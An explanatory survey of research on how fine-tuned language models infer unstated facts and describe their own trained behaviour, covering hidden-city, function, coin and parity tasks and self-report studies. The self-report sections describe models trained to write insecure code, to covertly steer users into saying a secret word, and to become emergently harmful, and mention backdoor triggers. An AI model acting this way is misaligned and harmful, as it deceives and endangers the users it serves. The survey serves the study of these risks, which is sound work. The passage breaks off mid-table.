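# How language models infer unstated facts, and describe their own trained behavior, from fine-tuning data

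## What it means to infer a fact from fine-tuning data

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, sometimes learn facts that no sentence in their training text states. In the standard example, *Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein, Choi and colleagues, 2024) fine-tuned GPT-3.5, an OpenAI chat model, by training it further on short questions and answers about Paris, which was labeled only "City 50337". About five thousand items concerned this label, and each gave a distance or compass direction, such as that City 50337 is 11,800 kilometers from Santiago or that it lies north of Kinshasa. None mentioned the city's name, country or cuisine. The model was then asked which city the label referred to. Across ten training runs, each with five hidden cities, it gave the right name 56 percent of the time on average.

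A single distance from a known city only places the hidden city somewhere on a circle on the globe. A second distance narrows the location to at most two points, and a third usually determines which is correct. The researchers also shifted each distance by a random amount of up to 200 kilometers and used only known cities at least 2,000 kilometers from the hidden one, so that no nearby city would reveal its location. A person given the list of distances could still find the city with a globe and a piece of string, but the model answered without seeing the list or writing out any reasoning.

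Paris in this example is a latent fact, meaning a fact or rule used to generate the training examples but stated in none of them. Treutlein and colleagues cared about such facts because a developer might delete every mention of some dangerous knowledge, such as how to make a pathogen, from a model's training text, and the model could still piece it together from hints in the remaining documents.

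A language model computes its output from its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, and from the prompt, the text it receives at that moment. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen set of examples, and it changes the weights. In-context learning leaves the weights unchanged, and the model picks up the pattern from examples in the prompt. In chain of thought, the model writes out intermediate steps, which a person can read, before its answer. Many experiments fine-tune through a LoRA (low-rank adaptation) adapter, a small set of added weights that training adjusts while the original weights stay fixed. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual formula. A layer that used to multiply its input x by a d × k matrix W now computes h = (W + (α/r)BA)x, where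 B (d × r) and A (r × k) are the trained matrices and α is a scaling constant. The rank r sets the adapter's capacity, since training now adjusts r(d + k) numbers instead of dk. For a 4,000 × 4,000 layer, a rank-1 adapter has 8,000 trainable numbers instead of 16 million.

### Stated facts and inferred facts

The model's inference about City 50337 is an example of out-of-context reasoning. Evans (2026), in *Out-of-Context Reasoning (OOCR) in LLMs*, uses the term when a model reaches a conclusion that requires non-trivial reasoning and none of that reasoning appears in its context. In his simplest example, which involves no fine-tuning, a model must say who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year Taylor Swift was born, without writing any intermediate steps. If it replies "Camilo José Cela", it has presumably combined two separate facts internally. Evans adds that other definitions are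 in use, and that researchers often cannot be sure whether a model reasoned or remembered the answer. In fine-tuning experiments, the term means that a model answers a question using training data that is not in the prompt, without writing out any reasoning.

Inferring a fact from fine-tuning data can mean two different things. In one, the training text contains the fact, and the model has to act on it. Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023), in *Taken out of context*, fine-tuned models on descriptions of seven invented chatbots, one of which, Pangolin, answers in German. The descriptions included no examples of Pangolin's answers. At test time, the researchers asked the model to answer an ordinary English question as Pangolin, without mentioning German. A correct reply was in German. If they had told the model in the prompt to reply in German, this would have been ordinary instruction-following.

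Even a fact stated in the fine-tuning data does not reliably turn into behavior, and the variety of its phrasings matters a good deal. When Berglund and colleagues fine-tuned the largest GPT-3 model on three hundred identical copies of each chatbot's description, it scored at most 6 percent across the seven chatbots, against 2 percent with no fine-tuning, a gap they put down to noise. When they replaced the copies with three hundred paraphrases, the score rose to 17 percent.

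Still, the fine-tuning data explicitly describe Pangolin, and those descriptions can be removed. Berglund and colleagues did this in a further experiment. They fine-tuned one model on all the chatbot descriptions and another on the same set without those of Pangolin. They then trained both by trial and error, with a reward for cheerful film reviews and a much larger, undisclosed reward for writing in German. After 500 training steps, the model trained on the Pangolin descriptions was writing German in 88 percent of its replies, while the other never found the larger reward.

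No single sentence could be removed from the training data to hide the identity of City 50337. The evidence is spread over thousands of items, each harmless and compatible with many cities. Inferring a latent fact from many training examples together is called inductive out-of-context reasoning. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) applies the term both to models that infer a hidden value, such as a city's identity, and to models that infer the behavior their own training is instilling.

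The model might infer the city during fine-tuning, or it might memorize the distances and work out the city only when asked. Treutlein and colleagues have some evidence against the second possibility. They put up to 200 of the distance and direction items in the prompt of a GPT-3.5 without the fine-tuning and did not let it write out steps. It did no better than chance-level baselines at identifying the cities. A model that cannot identify a city with the items in its prompt is unlikely to do so by recalling them. The comparison favors fine-tuning, since it supplied about 5,000 items per city and the researchers did not try to improve the in-context version. But going from 10 items to 200 barely helped, so adding more might not have helped either. Evans also thinks that some of the reasoning in such cases could be said to happen during training, as the model finds a compact way to store the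 data.

### The setup in symbols

Treutlein and colleagues describe all their tasks with one scheme. Let z be the latent fact, drawn from a set Z of possibilities. A function φ_T turns z into training documents, d₁, …, dₙ ~ φ_T(z), and the model is fine-tuned only on these documents. A second function φ_E turns the same z into test questions, Q ~ φ_E(z). The questions must differ in form from the training documents, and a model should be able to answer them well only if it has learned z. The test prompts contain no training documents.

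For the city, z is "City 50337 is Paris". The function φ_T picks a known city, computes its distance or direction from Paris, makes the distance less precise and puts the result into one of several phrasings. The function φ_E produces questions about which country City 50337 is in, or which of five dishes people commonly eat there. The options are boeuf bourguignon and four dishes from nearby countries. To answer the food question, the model must connect City 50337 to France and then France to the dish. The second step relies on what the model learned in pretraining, its original training on a vast body of general text. Some questions have z itself as the answer, such as "What city encodes to City 50337?", and Treutlein and colleagues call these reflection questions.

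Now let z be a behavior, in this case the rule "take the riskier option". Betley and colleagues introduced this version in 2025, and Bozoukov and colleagues reran it. φ_T generates choices such as one between a large reward with a 50 percent chance and a smaller guaranteed one, and the training answer is always the gamble. No example labels the gamble as risky. φ_E then generates questions about the model, such as whether it prefers risk or safety, to be answered in one word, or where it falls on a scale from 0 (completely risk-averse) to 100 (completely risk-seeking). In another version, the researchers tell the model that fine-tuning taught it a particular way of choosing between lotteries and ask it to identify that way. The answers are self-reports, meaning statements by a model about its own behavior. Researchers call accurate reports of learned behavior "behavioral self-awareness".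 The behavior can also be a backdoor, which appears only when the prompt contains a particular trigger. In that case, z consists of both the behavior and its trigger.

The requirement that only a model that has learned z can do well is harder to meet for a behavior than for a city. Getting better at predicting distances does not by itself make a model say "Paris". But "Which do you prefer: risk or safety?" is a choice between a risky option and a safe one, so a model trained to favor risky options might answer "risk" by doing what it was trained to do, without describing anything. The question about lotteries has this problem to a lesser degree, since a general pull toward the idea of risk would make the word "risky" more likely there too. Much of the disagreement about self-reports concerns this problem.

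### Why a test needs a baseline

A correct answer is weak evidence of inference unless we know how often the model would give it without the fine-tuning data. If City 50337 is Paris, a model that has learned nothing about the city might well guess Paris because it is famous. Fine-tuned GPT-3.5 models showed a strong bias toward famous places when the hidden city was Ankara: they answered Istanbul, even though the training data included distances to nearby Turkish cities. Treutlein and colleagues therefore used only large, well-known cities, which made the task learnable but also made lucky guesses more likely.

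The same model before fine-tuning is an obvious baseline but a weak one. It often refuses to answer because City 50337 wasn't in its training data, so its score is close to zero and almost any result looks like progress. For free-form answers, Treutlein and colleagues used a tougher baseline, which keeps the target answer and shuffles the names.

In one experiment on inferring hidden functions, researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on inputs and outputs of 19 simple functions, each labeled with a meaningless six-letter name. A typical example shows that a function turns 19 into 6. The function could divide by 3 and round down, or it could subtract 13, so one example isn't enough to identify it. At test time, the researchers give the model a function's name and ask for its definition. For the function x + 14, the score is how often the model answers "x + 14" when given that function's name, and the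 baseline is how often it gives the same answer for another function's name.

A model that has learned no link between names and functions might always answer "x + 14". With the right names, it is correct for one of the 19 functions, so it scores 1/19. With shuffled names, it is correct whenever the target is x + 14 and wrong for the other 18 targets, so its average is again 1/19. Because the two scores match, the test correctly indicates that the model has not learned the link.

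The baseline is the same, 1/19 or about 5.3 percent, for any model that always answers with one of the 19 valid definitions, provided the shuffled names are drawn at random from all 19. For each name, the model's probabilities of giving each definition add up to 1. Over all 19 names they add up to 19, and dividing by the 19 × 19 pairs of name and definition gives 19/361 = 1/19. If the draw leaves out the right name, the baseline becomes (1 − a)/18, where a is the model's real score. That is still 1/19 for a model at chance, but it falls toward zero as the model learns which name goes with which function. A model that sometimes gives an irrelevant reply also scores below 1/19 on the baseline, which makes the baseline easier to beat.

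Shuffling names doesn't help when the question is about the model itself, because there is only one subject to ask about. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) instead compared models' predictions about themselves with their predictions about "capable AI agents in general". The study showed twelve models, several of them among the most capable available at the time, the exact items of a behavioral test and asked each to predict how often it would, for example, drop a correct answer when a user pushed back. These predictions correlated with the model's measured behavior at +0.24 on average, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. The predictions about AI agents in general correlated at +0.28, so the +0.24 is not good evidence of self-knowledge. These models had no newly planted behavior to report, so the result does not carry over directly to the risk-taking experiments.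 It does show that a self-report is better evidence of self-knowledge if it predicts the model's behavior more accurately than the model's answers about AI agents in general.

Researchers interpret the evidence in four ways. Treutlein and colleagues hold that fine-tuned models can piece together a fact that no training document contains, put it into words and use it. Betley and colleagues, and later Bozoukov and colleagues, extend this claim to models' knowledge of themselves, arguing that a model can describe a behavior it learned from examples that never describe it. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (Wang, Engels and colleagues, 2025) attributes many of these results to a simpler mechanism, in which LoRA fine-tuning in effect adds a fixed vector, called a steering vector, to the model's internal activations and so pushes its output toward a concept it already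 had. Blandfort and Pawar conclude that a model's description of its own behavior mostly reflects a general picture of AI assistants, with a flattering bias.

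## The view that models piece together facts no document states

*Connecting the Dots* uses five tasks, including the hidden cities task. The researchers ran all five on GPT-3.5 and four of them on GPT-4 as well. Both models are now old, so their scores are a poor guide to how a current model would do. The experiments are still the fullest evidence that a model can combine scattered clues from its fine-tuning data into a fact it can state and use. The tasks also differ considerably, so an explanation that works for one may well fail for another.

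### Finding a city from its distances

City 50337 was one of five hidden cities, along with São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos. For each hidden city, the researchers picked 500 known cities, wrote a distance question and a direction question about each, and phrased every question in five ways, which made 5,000 items. Another 45 items per hidden city compared it with itself or with the other four, bringing the full training set to 25,225 items.

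Paris is about 11,650 kilometers from Santiago. Someone who knows only this about a place knows that it lies somewhere on a circle around Santiago. Paris is also about 6,050 kilometers from Kinshasa, and the circle for that distance crosses the first at only two points, Paris and a point in the southern Indian Ocean, southeast of Mauritius. The distance to Sydney distinguishes them, since Paris is nearly 17,000 kilometers from Sydney and the point in the ocean only about 7,800. Some pairs of cities locate Paris much less reliably. Santiago and Sydney lie almost on a single great circle with Paris, so the circles around them barely touch, and a small error in either distance moves the crossing point a long way or leaves none.

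Random errors in the training distances largely cancel out over 500 known cities, so a person with the whole list and a computer could place the hidden city to within some tens of kilometers. The models were much less precise. Their predicted distances for far-off cities that did not appear in the training set were wrong by 283 kilometers on average, a little more than the distance from Paris to Brussels. If they located the hidden city about that roughly, they could hardly have picked Paris out of all the towns of northern France by position alone, and its fame must have helped. Treutlein and colleagues report that the models can tell London from Paris but have trouble telling Paris from a small French city. The 56 percent score therefore measures how often a model finds the right city among the world's famous ones, which still requires using the clues, since London and Berlin are famous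 too.

Every training item and test question also opened with an instruction describing a GPS company that gives cities ID codes and an assistant with access to the cities' real names. This made the task easier, because the models only had to infer which real city "City 50337" stood for.

For the country questions, the researchers offered France alongside other neighbors of Belgium, because a model without fine-tuning tends to pick the country in the middle when choosing among France and its own neighbors. For the food questions, GPT-4 listed typical dishes, and the researchers kept only those that GPT-3.5 could match to the right country. On average, the fine-tuned models gave the correct dish a probability of 57 percent, compared with 20 percent for a blind guess among five options.

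The models were worse at predicting City 50337's distance from cities less than 2,000 kilometers away, which fits poorly with the idea that they had simply worked out where it was. The researchers suspect that the models had trouble producing distances unlike those in training. A model could name Paris and still misjudge how far City 50337 is from a place near Paris. A person who had identified the city would be unlikely to make that mistake.

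### Functions, with names and without

In the Functions task, each of the 96,000 training documents was a few lines of Python that used one or more of the 19 functions and printed an output. About half of the documents showed plain inputs and outputs, with inputs from −99 to 98, or roughly 13 documents for each combination of function and input. The rest used eight of the functions in small calculations, such as applying one function to the output of another.

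The fine-tuned models wrote correct Python definitions for most of the simple functions. They did worse on functions that both multiply and add, such as 3x + 2. They could also invert a function, finding an input that would give a stated output, although the training documents only went from input to output. Other researchers had found that models trained on "A is B" often cannot answer questions that start from B. Treutlein and colleagues suspect that the fine-tuned models avoided this problem because they had learned during pretraining how to invert simple functions.

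The researchers tested whether GPT-3.5 was only recognizing x + 14, which it may have seen many times in pretraining next to examples of its inputs and outputs. They fine-tuned models on additions and subtractions with arbitrary constants of up to 1,000, and the models still did well, even on x + 883. Few web pages can contain a list of numbers next to the same numbers plus 883, so the models are unlikely to have succeeded here by recognizing a familiar function. They did already know what addition is, though, and needed to find only the constant.

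Combining two functions was much harder for the models. The researchers tested this on nine functions that return numbers and that had appeared only as plain inputs and outputs. The models beat the baseline by 6 percentage points when applying one function to the output of another, and by 20 points when adding or subtracting two outputs. Because the models could not otherwise do the task, the researchers first trained them on questions of the same kind that used the other eight functions. No other test in the study included such training.

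Some failures remain unexplained. The models defined x − 1 correctly about 65 percent of the time but showed no sign of being able to define x + 5. They often answered x + 2, x + 1 or x + 3 instead, so they seem to have learned that the function adds a small number without being able to specify which. Sometimes the function's random name interfered. When it began with "py", a model might reply with the kind of memory address that Python prints for a function. The researchers acknowledge that scores for single functions are noisy and might change in another set of runs.

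The name may matter a great deal in this kind of inference. "City 50337" appears in every document about the hidden city, so it gives the model something to attach the clues to and signals that there is something to learn. Shaki, La Malfa and colleagues tested an extreme case in *Out-of-Context Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They trained only the embeddings of new words (the lists of numbers that represent those words inside the model) on statements such as a < b and b < c, so everything the model learned about a, b and c had to be in the representations of the names. They then tested whether the model would accept a < c. Performance varied with the complexity of the task.

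Treutlein and colleagues removed the names in a task called Mixture of Functions. Each fine-tuning run used two of five functions (x + 5, 3x, x − 1, x divided by 2 and rounded down, and the remainder of x divided by 2). Each of the 6,000 training documents showed three inputs and their outputs for one of the run's two functions, chosen at random. No document contained the function's name or any hint that there were two functions. The researchers fine-tuned 20 GPT-3.5 models this way, two for each possible pair.

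At test time, a model was given all five functions and had to select the two used in its training. There are ten possible pairs, so random guessing would be right a tenth of the time. The fine-tuned models did better than the baseline, but Treutlein and colleagues call the performance poor in absolute terms. The models had learned the training task almost perfectly, so the difficulty lay in reporting what they had learned. They also answered that there were two functions more often than a model without the training did.

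This is good evidence that a model does not strictly need a name, but weaker evidence that it can do without any cue. The researchers began the test questions with a copy of the training format with the outputs blanked out, because this helped, and they acknowledge that the model still had to connect what it had learned with a particular format.

### Coins and parities

In the Coins task, each document gave the result of a single flip of one of four coins, which had neutral names such as KLS. A single flip is little evidence of a coin's bias, so a model could not learn the bias from a handful of documents, as it might learn a function from a few examples or even one lucky one. Two coins were fair, one favored heads and one favored tails. The biased coins landed on their favored side 70 percent of the time in half of the runs and 80 percent in the other half.

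A short calculation gives the number of flips that it takes to tell these two biases apart. Suppose we flip a coin n times and guess 0.8 if the number of heads is above some threshold. With a bias of 0.7 we expect 0.7n heads, with a standard deviation of √(0.21n). With a bias of 0.8 we expect 0.8n heads, with a standard deviation of √(0.16n). For an error rate of 10 percent each way, the threshold must be 1.28 standard deviations above 0.7n and also 1.28 standard deviations below 0.8n:

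0.7n + 1.28√(0.21n) = 0.8n − 1.28√(0.16n)

√n = 1.28 × (√0.21 + √0.16) / 0.1 ≈ 11.0

n ≈ 121

The threshold is then about 91 heads. This calculation approximates the number of heads with a smooth bell curve. Treutlein and colleagues used the exact probabilities and got 122 flips, or 200 for an error rate of 5 percent. These figures are only approximate for their dataset, in which the proportions were exact. Each coin had 100 documents for each of 15 phrasings, and a coin with a bias of 0.8 landed on its favored side in exactly 80 of every 100. Still, no model could distinguish a bias of 0.7 from one of 0.8 without using many documents.

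The fine-tuned models did pick up the difference, but it showed only when they were compared with one another. When a question offered 0.7 and 0.8 as the two options, every model preferred 0.8, so asking a model trained on 0.7 would have produced the wrong answer. The models trained on 0.8 preferred it more strongly, however. By comparing the probabilities that the models gave to each option, the researchers could sort 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models and all 8 GPT-4 models into the right group.

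The models also exaggerated the biases during training. They predicted heads with a probability of more than 0.9 for a coin that lands heads 80 percent of the time, and about 0.82 for a 70 percent coin. A model that reports 0.8 for a 70 percent coin may therefore be correctly reporting what it learned. The researchers tested this by scoring the answers against the learned values instead of the true ones, but the results were inconclusive. Multiple-choice scores did not change, and on a question that required the probability itself, GPT-3.5 did worse and GPT-4 did better.

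To answer many of the easier coin questions, a model only needs to know which side a coin favors. In one, the model can bet either 25 or 75 on heads, and the right bet depends on the coin. A model could answer such a question using a simple association that training creates between the name KLS and the letter H. GPT-3.5 could answer these easier questions, but it failed to tell a biased coin from a fair one.

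Simple association is a much less promising explanation of the Parity Learning results. There were eight variables with random names, four equal to 1 and four equal to 0. Each document added four to six of them together and gave only the parity of the total, 0 if it was even and 1 if it was odd. Suppose X1 + X2 + X3 + X4 is odd. This rules out half of the possible assignments of values, but X1 could still be 0 or 1, because the sum of the other three could be odd or even. Counting how often X1 appears in odd totals doesn't help either, because half of the variables are 1, so the other terms make the total odd about as often as even, whatever X1 is. A learner has to combine the parities of several totals, as in solving simultaneous equations. Eight independent parities are enough to identify the correct one of the 256 possible assignments.

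After fine-tuning on 32,000 such documents, GPT-3.5 gave the correct value of a variable an average probability of 80 percent, where guessing would give 50. The models could also use the values, for example to predict which of two words a program would print if a variable was equal to 1. For several of these uses, the researchers had to include a few examples with other variables in the prompt, because the fine-tuned models tended to answer everything with 0 or 1.

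The claim that no single document contains the answer is not quite true of this task. A variable can appear twice in the same sum, and then it cancels out, since adding it twice never changes the parity. About 18 percent of the five-term sums reduce to a single variable this way and so reveal its value. If the three lengths of sum were equally common, these would make up 6 percent of the training set, or nearly 2,000 documents. But a model would have to detect the cancellation to get the value from such a sum, and GPT-3.5 could not even do the training task with 200 of the documents in its context.

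### Fine-tuning against examples in the prompt

Treutlein and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 the training documents in the prompt for all five tasks, and on average it did worse than the fine-tuned models on every task. It essentially failed on the tasks about cities, coins and parities, but it beat the baselines in Functions and Mixture of Functions. It was also better than the fine-tuned models at applying one function to the output of another. GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, did better than GPT-3.5 on the city questions that the researchers tried, but still worse than the fine-tuned models.

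The researchers take these failures as evidence that the fine-tuned models inferred the hidden facts during training rather than working them out from recalled examples when asked. The argument is good for cities, coins and parities but much weaker for functions, because GPT-3.5 could partly work out a function from examples in its prompt. A fine-tuned model might therefore recall some training examples when asked for the definition and work it out then.

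These results do not show that fine-tuning is generally a better way to learn than learning from the prompt, and the researchers explicitly say they do not claim this. Fine-tuning used far more data, up to 32,000 documents for parities against at most 200 in the prompt. The ban on writing out steps probably also hurt the models that had to work from a list of numbers in the prompt. The researchers had also chosen the tasks to show off inference from fine-tuning.

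When both methods get the same information, though, prompting often does better than fine-tuning. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) tested Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash on facts written in invented words, so that it could not have learned the answers in pretraining. One document might say that all glon are yomp and all troff are glon, and the question was whether all troff are yomp. Fine-tuned models did somewhat better than chance on such questions, while the same model with the documents in its prompt did far better. When the researchers tested one-sentence descriptions of fictional celebrities in the opposite order from training, fine-tuning scored close to zero and prompting was almost perfect.

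The gap between prompting and fine-tuning was smaller in a larger and more connected set of facts, which covered 110 categories of animals and objects in 2,200 short articles. When the only fact the training set gave about a category was which larger category it belonged to, prompting hardly helped. Lampinen and colleagues improved fine-tuning by having a model read the documents in its prompt and write down what followed from them, then adding these inferences to the training data. Fine-tuning on the enlarged set often did better than prompting.

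The two studies may not conflict. Each question about glon and troff depends on one or two sentences, which a prompt puts side by side. To find a city, a model has to combine many distances that are almost useless alone. Training might be well suited to that because it makes thousands of small adjustments to the same weights. This is a guess, since the studies used different models as well as different tasks.

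A theoretical paper, *When Thoughts Become Memory* (2026), gives another reason for caution. It uses information theory to put limits on how much a model can gain from data in its prompt and from fine-tuning. Under the paper's assumptions, if all the data fit into the prompt and the model retains them, then

gain from fine-tuning − gain from prompting ≤ decoding loss

where the decoding loss is the information that is present in the prompt but that the model fails to use. A win for fine-tuning in that situation is a sign that the model reads its prompt badly. The bound does not apply directly to the city experiment, because most of the data did not fit. Fine-tuning may have won partly because it used 25 times as many documents. But extra examples in the prompt had barely helped GPT-3.5, so it was probably also making poor use of what it had.

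### How much the five tasks can support

Several choices that made the experiments work also make them less like ordinary training. The hidden cities were famous. The researchers wrote most of the documents as Python code because this improved the results in early trials. Each training set contained thousands of documents, all about the same narrow task. Treutlein and colleagues add that the results vary a lot between runs and depend on the wording of the questions, especially in Mixture of Functions. They think the models of 2024 were unlikely to show the ability in situations that matter for safety.

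A developer who removes dangerous knowledge from a training set would be dealing with pretraining data, which are far messier than a purpose-built dataset. The researchers note that the huge number of irrelevant documents could bury the clues, but that the greater variety could help a model learn the fact itself and not just one way of completing a sentence. The chatbot experiments of Berglund and colleagues give some support to the argument from variety, since training on three hundred paraphrases of a description worked and training on three hundred identical copies did not. But the text in those experiments stated the fact outright, so they show little about clues scattered among unrelated documents.

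A bigger obstacle to extending the result is that the hidden facts were small. The values of eight variables hold at most eight bits of information, and picking one city from a few hundred famous ones takes about the same. The recipe for a pathogen is a long sequence of steps, many of which have to be right. GPT-3.5 could define single functions but could barely chain two of them, so it is hard to believe it could have assembled such a recipe from hints. The five tasks don't show how far newer models could get.

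One can also accept the results but doubt that "reasoning" is the right word for them. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Generalization or Hallucination?* that when models learn new facts through fine-tuning, the same mechanism, associating concepts with one another, leads them to draw correct conclusions in some cases and make things up in others. If they are right, a correct inference from training data is weaker evidence of sound reasoning than it seems, because the same process would have produced a false one from slightly different data. The baselines in the five tasks don't rule this out, because they show only that the models' answers depend on the training data, and associations can depend on it too. Parity Learning is the hardest task for this account to explain, since any one variable has almost no association with the answer.

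Later studies have mostly addressed new questions instead of repeating all five tasks on newer models. Treutlein and colleagues repeated Parity Learning on two sizes of Llama 3, an open model from Meta, with twelve times as much training, and both beat the baseline. This at least shows that the effect does not depend on a hidden feature of OpenAI's fine-tuning service. Wang and colleagues reran Locations and Functions to look for the mechanism and found that a steering vector could account for much of the effect.

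### Combining examples with facts from earlier training

In the five tasks, models got everything specific to the hidden fact from the examples and the rest from general knowledge. *Out-of-Context Abduction* tested whether a model could also match examples with a description from earlier fine-tuning. Abduction means inferring the best explanation for an observation. For example, if the lawn is wet, it has probably rained, unless the day was dry and there is a sprinkler on the grass.

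The study used GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini. Each was trained on 300 questions and answers about each of three fictional chatbots. Pangolin replies in German, Albatross answers only "yes" or "no" and is always wrong, and Axolotl uses words that begin with vowels. The training included no examples of the chatbots' replies. The researchers then put one or more replies in one chatbot's style in the prompt, as if the model had written them, and asked the model for its name and a description of its behavior.

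Before it saw any replies, GPT-4o called itself Pangolin 49 percent of the time. After one or more German replies, it did so at least 84 percent of the time, and the next most common name, Axolotl, came up less than 1 percent of the time. The German replies therefore strengthened a leaning GPT-4o already had. It showed no such effect with the other two chatbots, and was less likely to call itself Axolotl after seeing replies full of words beginning with vowels. GPT-4o mini failed with all three names. The models were better at describing the behavior than at naming the chatbot. Describing the behavior was easier because the prompt contained examples of it.

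Another experiment kept both the descriptions and the examples out of the prompt. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o in seven rounds on replies with a rising share of words that begin with vowels. The share was 30 to 40 percent in the first round and more than 90 percent in the last. The model already trained on the chatbot descriptions reached an average of about 50 percent after four rounds, while a model without that training took all seven. Through the second round, as its replies came to resemble Axolotl's, the first model also called itself Axolotl more often. After that it mostly did so less often, and from the sixth round on, less often than at the start. The decline may be ordinary forgetting, in which newer training overwrites older training, but the researchers are not sure.

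The faster learning would be stronger evidence if the two models had differed only in their knowledge of Axolotl, but the model that needed seven rounds had read no descriptions of any chatbot. Berglund and colleagues had made a better comparison in their film-review experiment, where they removed only the descriptions of Pangolin. In the Axolotl experiment, training on descriptions also made the model's replies shorter, and the researchers do not know how this affected the results.

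Even the success with Pangolin has two possible explanations. GPT-4o might first recognize that the replies are in German and then recall which chatbot replies in German. Or training on the descriptions might only have associated the name with the behavior, so that German text brings up the word "Pangolin" directly. *Out-of-Context Abduction* suggests questions that could distinguish these explanations, but the experiments asked only for a name and a behavior. A model that works in steps should be able to say which chatbot would not have written the replies, or whether the one that did shares its name with an amphibian. An association between German and "Pangolin" would not be enough to answer either question.

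## The view that models can describe what they were trained to do

In most of the tasks in *Connecting the Dots*, the hidden fact was about something outside the model, and a made-up name such as "City 50337" linked the clues. Betley and colleagues instead hid a policy, a rule for how the model itself acts, and their training examples had no such name to link them. The closest equivalent was the word "you" in the test questions.

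Models trained this way could often describe the policy. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) gives the example of a model that learned to write insecure code and could then state "The code I write is insecure".

Researchers disagree about what a model needs to produce such a sentence. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) holds that it must use privileged access to its own internals, which roughly means information about its workings that nobody could get just by reading its outputs. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, are more careful, pointing out only that the model can't be repeating a training sentence like "GPT-4o is risk-seeking", because there was none. Either the model has some introspective access to its tendencies, or the training that made it take risks also made it call itself a risk-taker. The second possibility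 is much less interesting, but it is hard to rule out.

### The three behaviors and the questions about them

Cocola (2025) reran the risk experiment on GPT-4o and gives examples of the training questions. In one, the model chooses between two meme-themed investments, one that returns a certain $50 and one that returns either $150 or nothing. In another, it chooses between exploring a galaxy with 100 stars and one with either 200 stars or none. The model must answer with a single letter, A or B, so it is never trained to write about risk.

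Bozoukov and colleagues trained Gemma 2 9B, a small open model from Google, on choices of this kind. They then asked it the earlier questions about itself, such as whether it prefers risk or safety. They counted all of its answers as self-aware, meaning the answers matched the trained behavior.

For the second behavior, they fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B, an open programming model, to write software with security flaws, such as C code that leaks memory. They asked the model whether it writes secure or insecure code, whether its code is vulnerable, and how secure its code is on a scale from 0 (extremely insecure) to 100 (completely secure). They counted 82 percent of the answers as self-aware. The correct rating here is low, whereas the correct rating for a risk-seeking model is high, so a general habit of giving high numbers could not produce both results.

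The third behavior is a strategy for a game called Make Me Say. The model chats with someone who doesn't know about the game and tries to get that person to say a secret word. It wins if the person says the word, the model never does, and the person cannot guess the word afterward. Bozoukov and colleagues trained Gemma 2 27B to play for the word "ring" or the word "spring". They then asked it in several ways which word it wanted the user to say. Depending on the question, the model had to pick the word from a list of ten, give its dictionary definition, describe a situation in which it would come up naturally, or name a film with the word in its title. In another question, they told the model that the user had said "ring" and asked how it felt. The model gave self-aware answers 72 percent of the time for "ring" and 68 percent for "spring".

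Those scores come from large adapters, though a rank-1 adapter did nearly as well. Bozoukov and colleagues do not give scores for the models before fine-tuning, so the 82 percent for insecure code is hard to interpret. An ordinary model would presumably say its code is secure, so the change was probably large. But a model that picked "secure" or "insecure" at random would be right half the time. The result for "ring" is easier to interpret, at least for the list of ten words, where a random pick would be right a tenth of the time.

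### Opposite training, opposite reports

The main argument for self-knowledge rests on comparing two copies of one model. Cocola fine-tuned one copy of GPT-4o to take risks and another to avoid them, and Wang and colleagues trained risky and safe versions of Gemma 3 12B. The risky copy tends to describe itself as risky and the safe copy as safe. Both copies start with the same general knowledge of AI assistants, so if their self-descriptions came only from that knowledge, the copies would describe themselves the same way.

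I think this argument succeeds against that one explanation.

 It leaves open how the fine-tuning changed the reports, and here Cocola's details matter.

Cocola asked each model 100 times for a single word describing the attitude that fine-tuning had given it. The risk-taking model answered "bold" most often. The two models' ratings of their own risk orientation, on a scale from 0 to 10, also differed clearly. Cocola trained another pair of models on bare lotteries, where each option is just two payoffs with their probabilities. Their choices on test questions confirmed that these models had learned their preferences, but they were bad at describing them. Both the risk-seeking and the risk-averse model answered "optimistic" most often, and their numerical ratings were inconsistent.

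If a model reported its policy by examining it, a preference for risky lotteries should be about as easy to report as a preference for risky galaxies. A change of personality would explain the difference better because, unlike a table of payoffs, a story about galaxies suggests an adventurous character. Cocola found signs of such a change. The model trained on risky choices tended to pick edgier answers to multiple-choice questions about careers, weekends and media. It also became more likely to prefer "alternative conspiracy media", a subject absent from its training data. The model trained on lotteries changed less.

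In a final experiment, Cocola trained a model for 16 steps on risky choices and then for 16 steps on safe ones. The model's risk-taking and edgier preferences rose and fell together. This is a small study by one person, but it gives reason to suspect that the self-reports come from a change in personality.

### Training a model to be harmful and back again

Emergent misalignment is the tendency of a model fine-tuned on one narrow kind of bad example, such as insecure code, to become harmful on unrelated subjects. Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) ran a larger experiment in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* to test whether such models also describe themselves as harmful. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 and its smaller versions, mini and nano, on either 800 trivia questions with wrong answers or 6,000 coding tasks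 with insecure solutions. They then tried to reverse the effect by training the same models on correct trivia answers or secure code.

The harm test used 320 prompts designed to provoke harmful replies, such as a request for help forging a diploma. Each model answered every prompt ten times, GPT-4.1 scored the answers for harmfulness, and only the worst of the ten counted.

The researchers used four kinds of questions to measure how the model assessed itself. The model chose between two words, such as "harmless" and "harmful", rated itself from 0 to 10, or said how well a statement about its character described it. In the fourth format, the prompt gave a rule, for example that harmless agents always answer in French and harmful agents in German, and the researchers looked at which language the model used to answer an unrelated question. They tested six pairs of traits, with 500 prompts for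 each pair and format. They also varied the wording, reversed the order of the options and swapped the languages, so that a preference for German or for the first option would cancel out.

The table gives average scores from 0 (harmless) to 1 (harmful) before fine-tuning, after training on the bad examples, and after training on the good ones. The self-ratings are for the harmless–harmful pair.

| Model and training data | Measured harm | Self-rated harm |
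|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, trivia | 0.07 → 0.80 → 0.18 | 0.00 → 0.64 → 0.00 |
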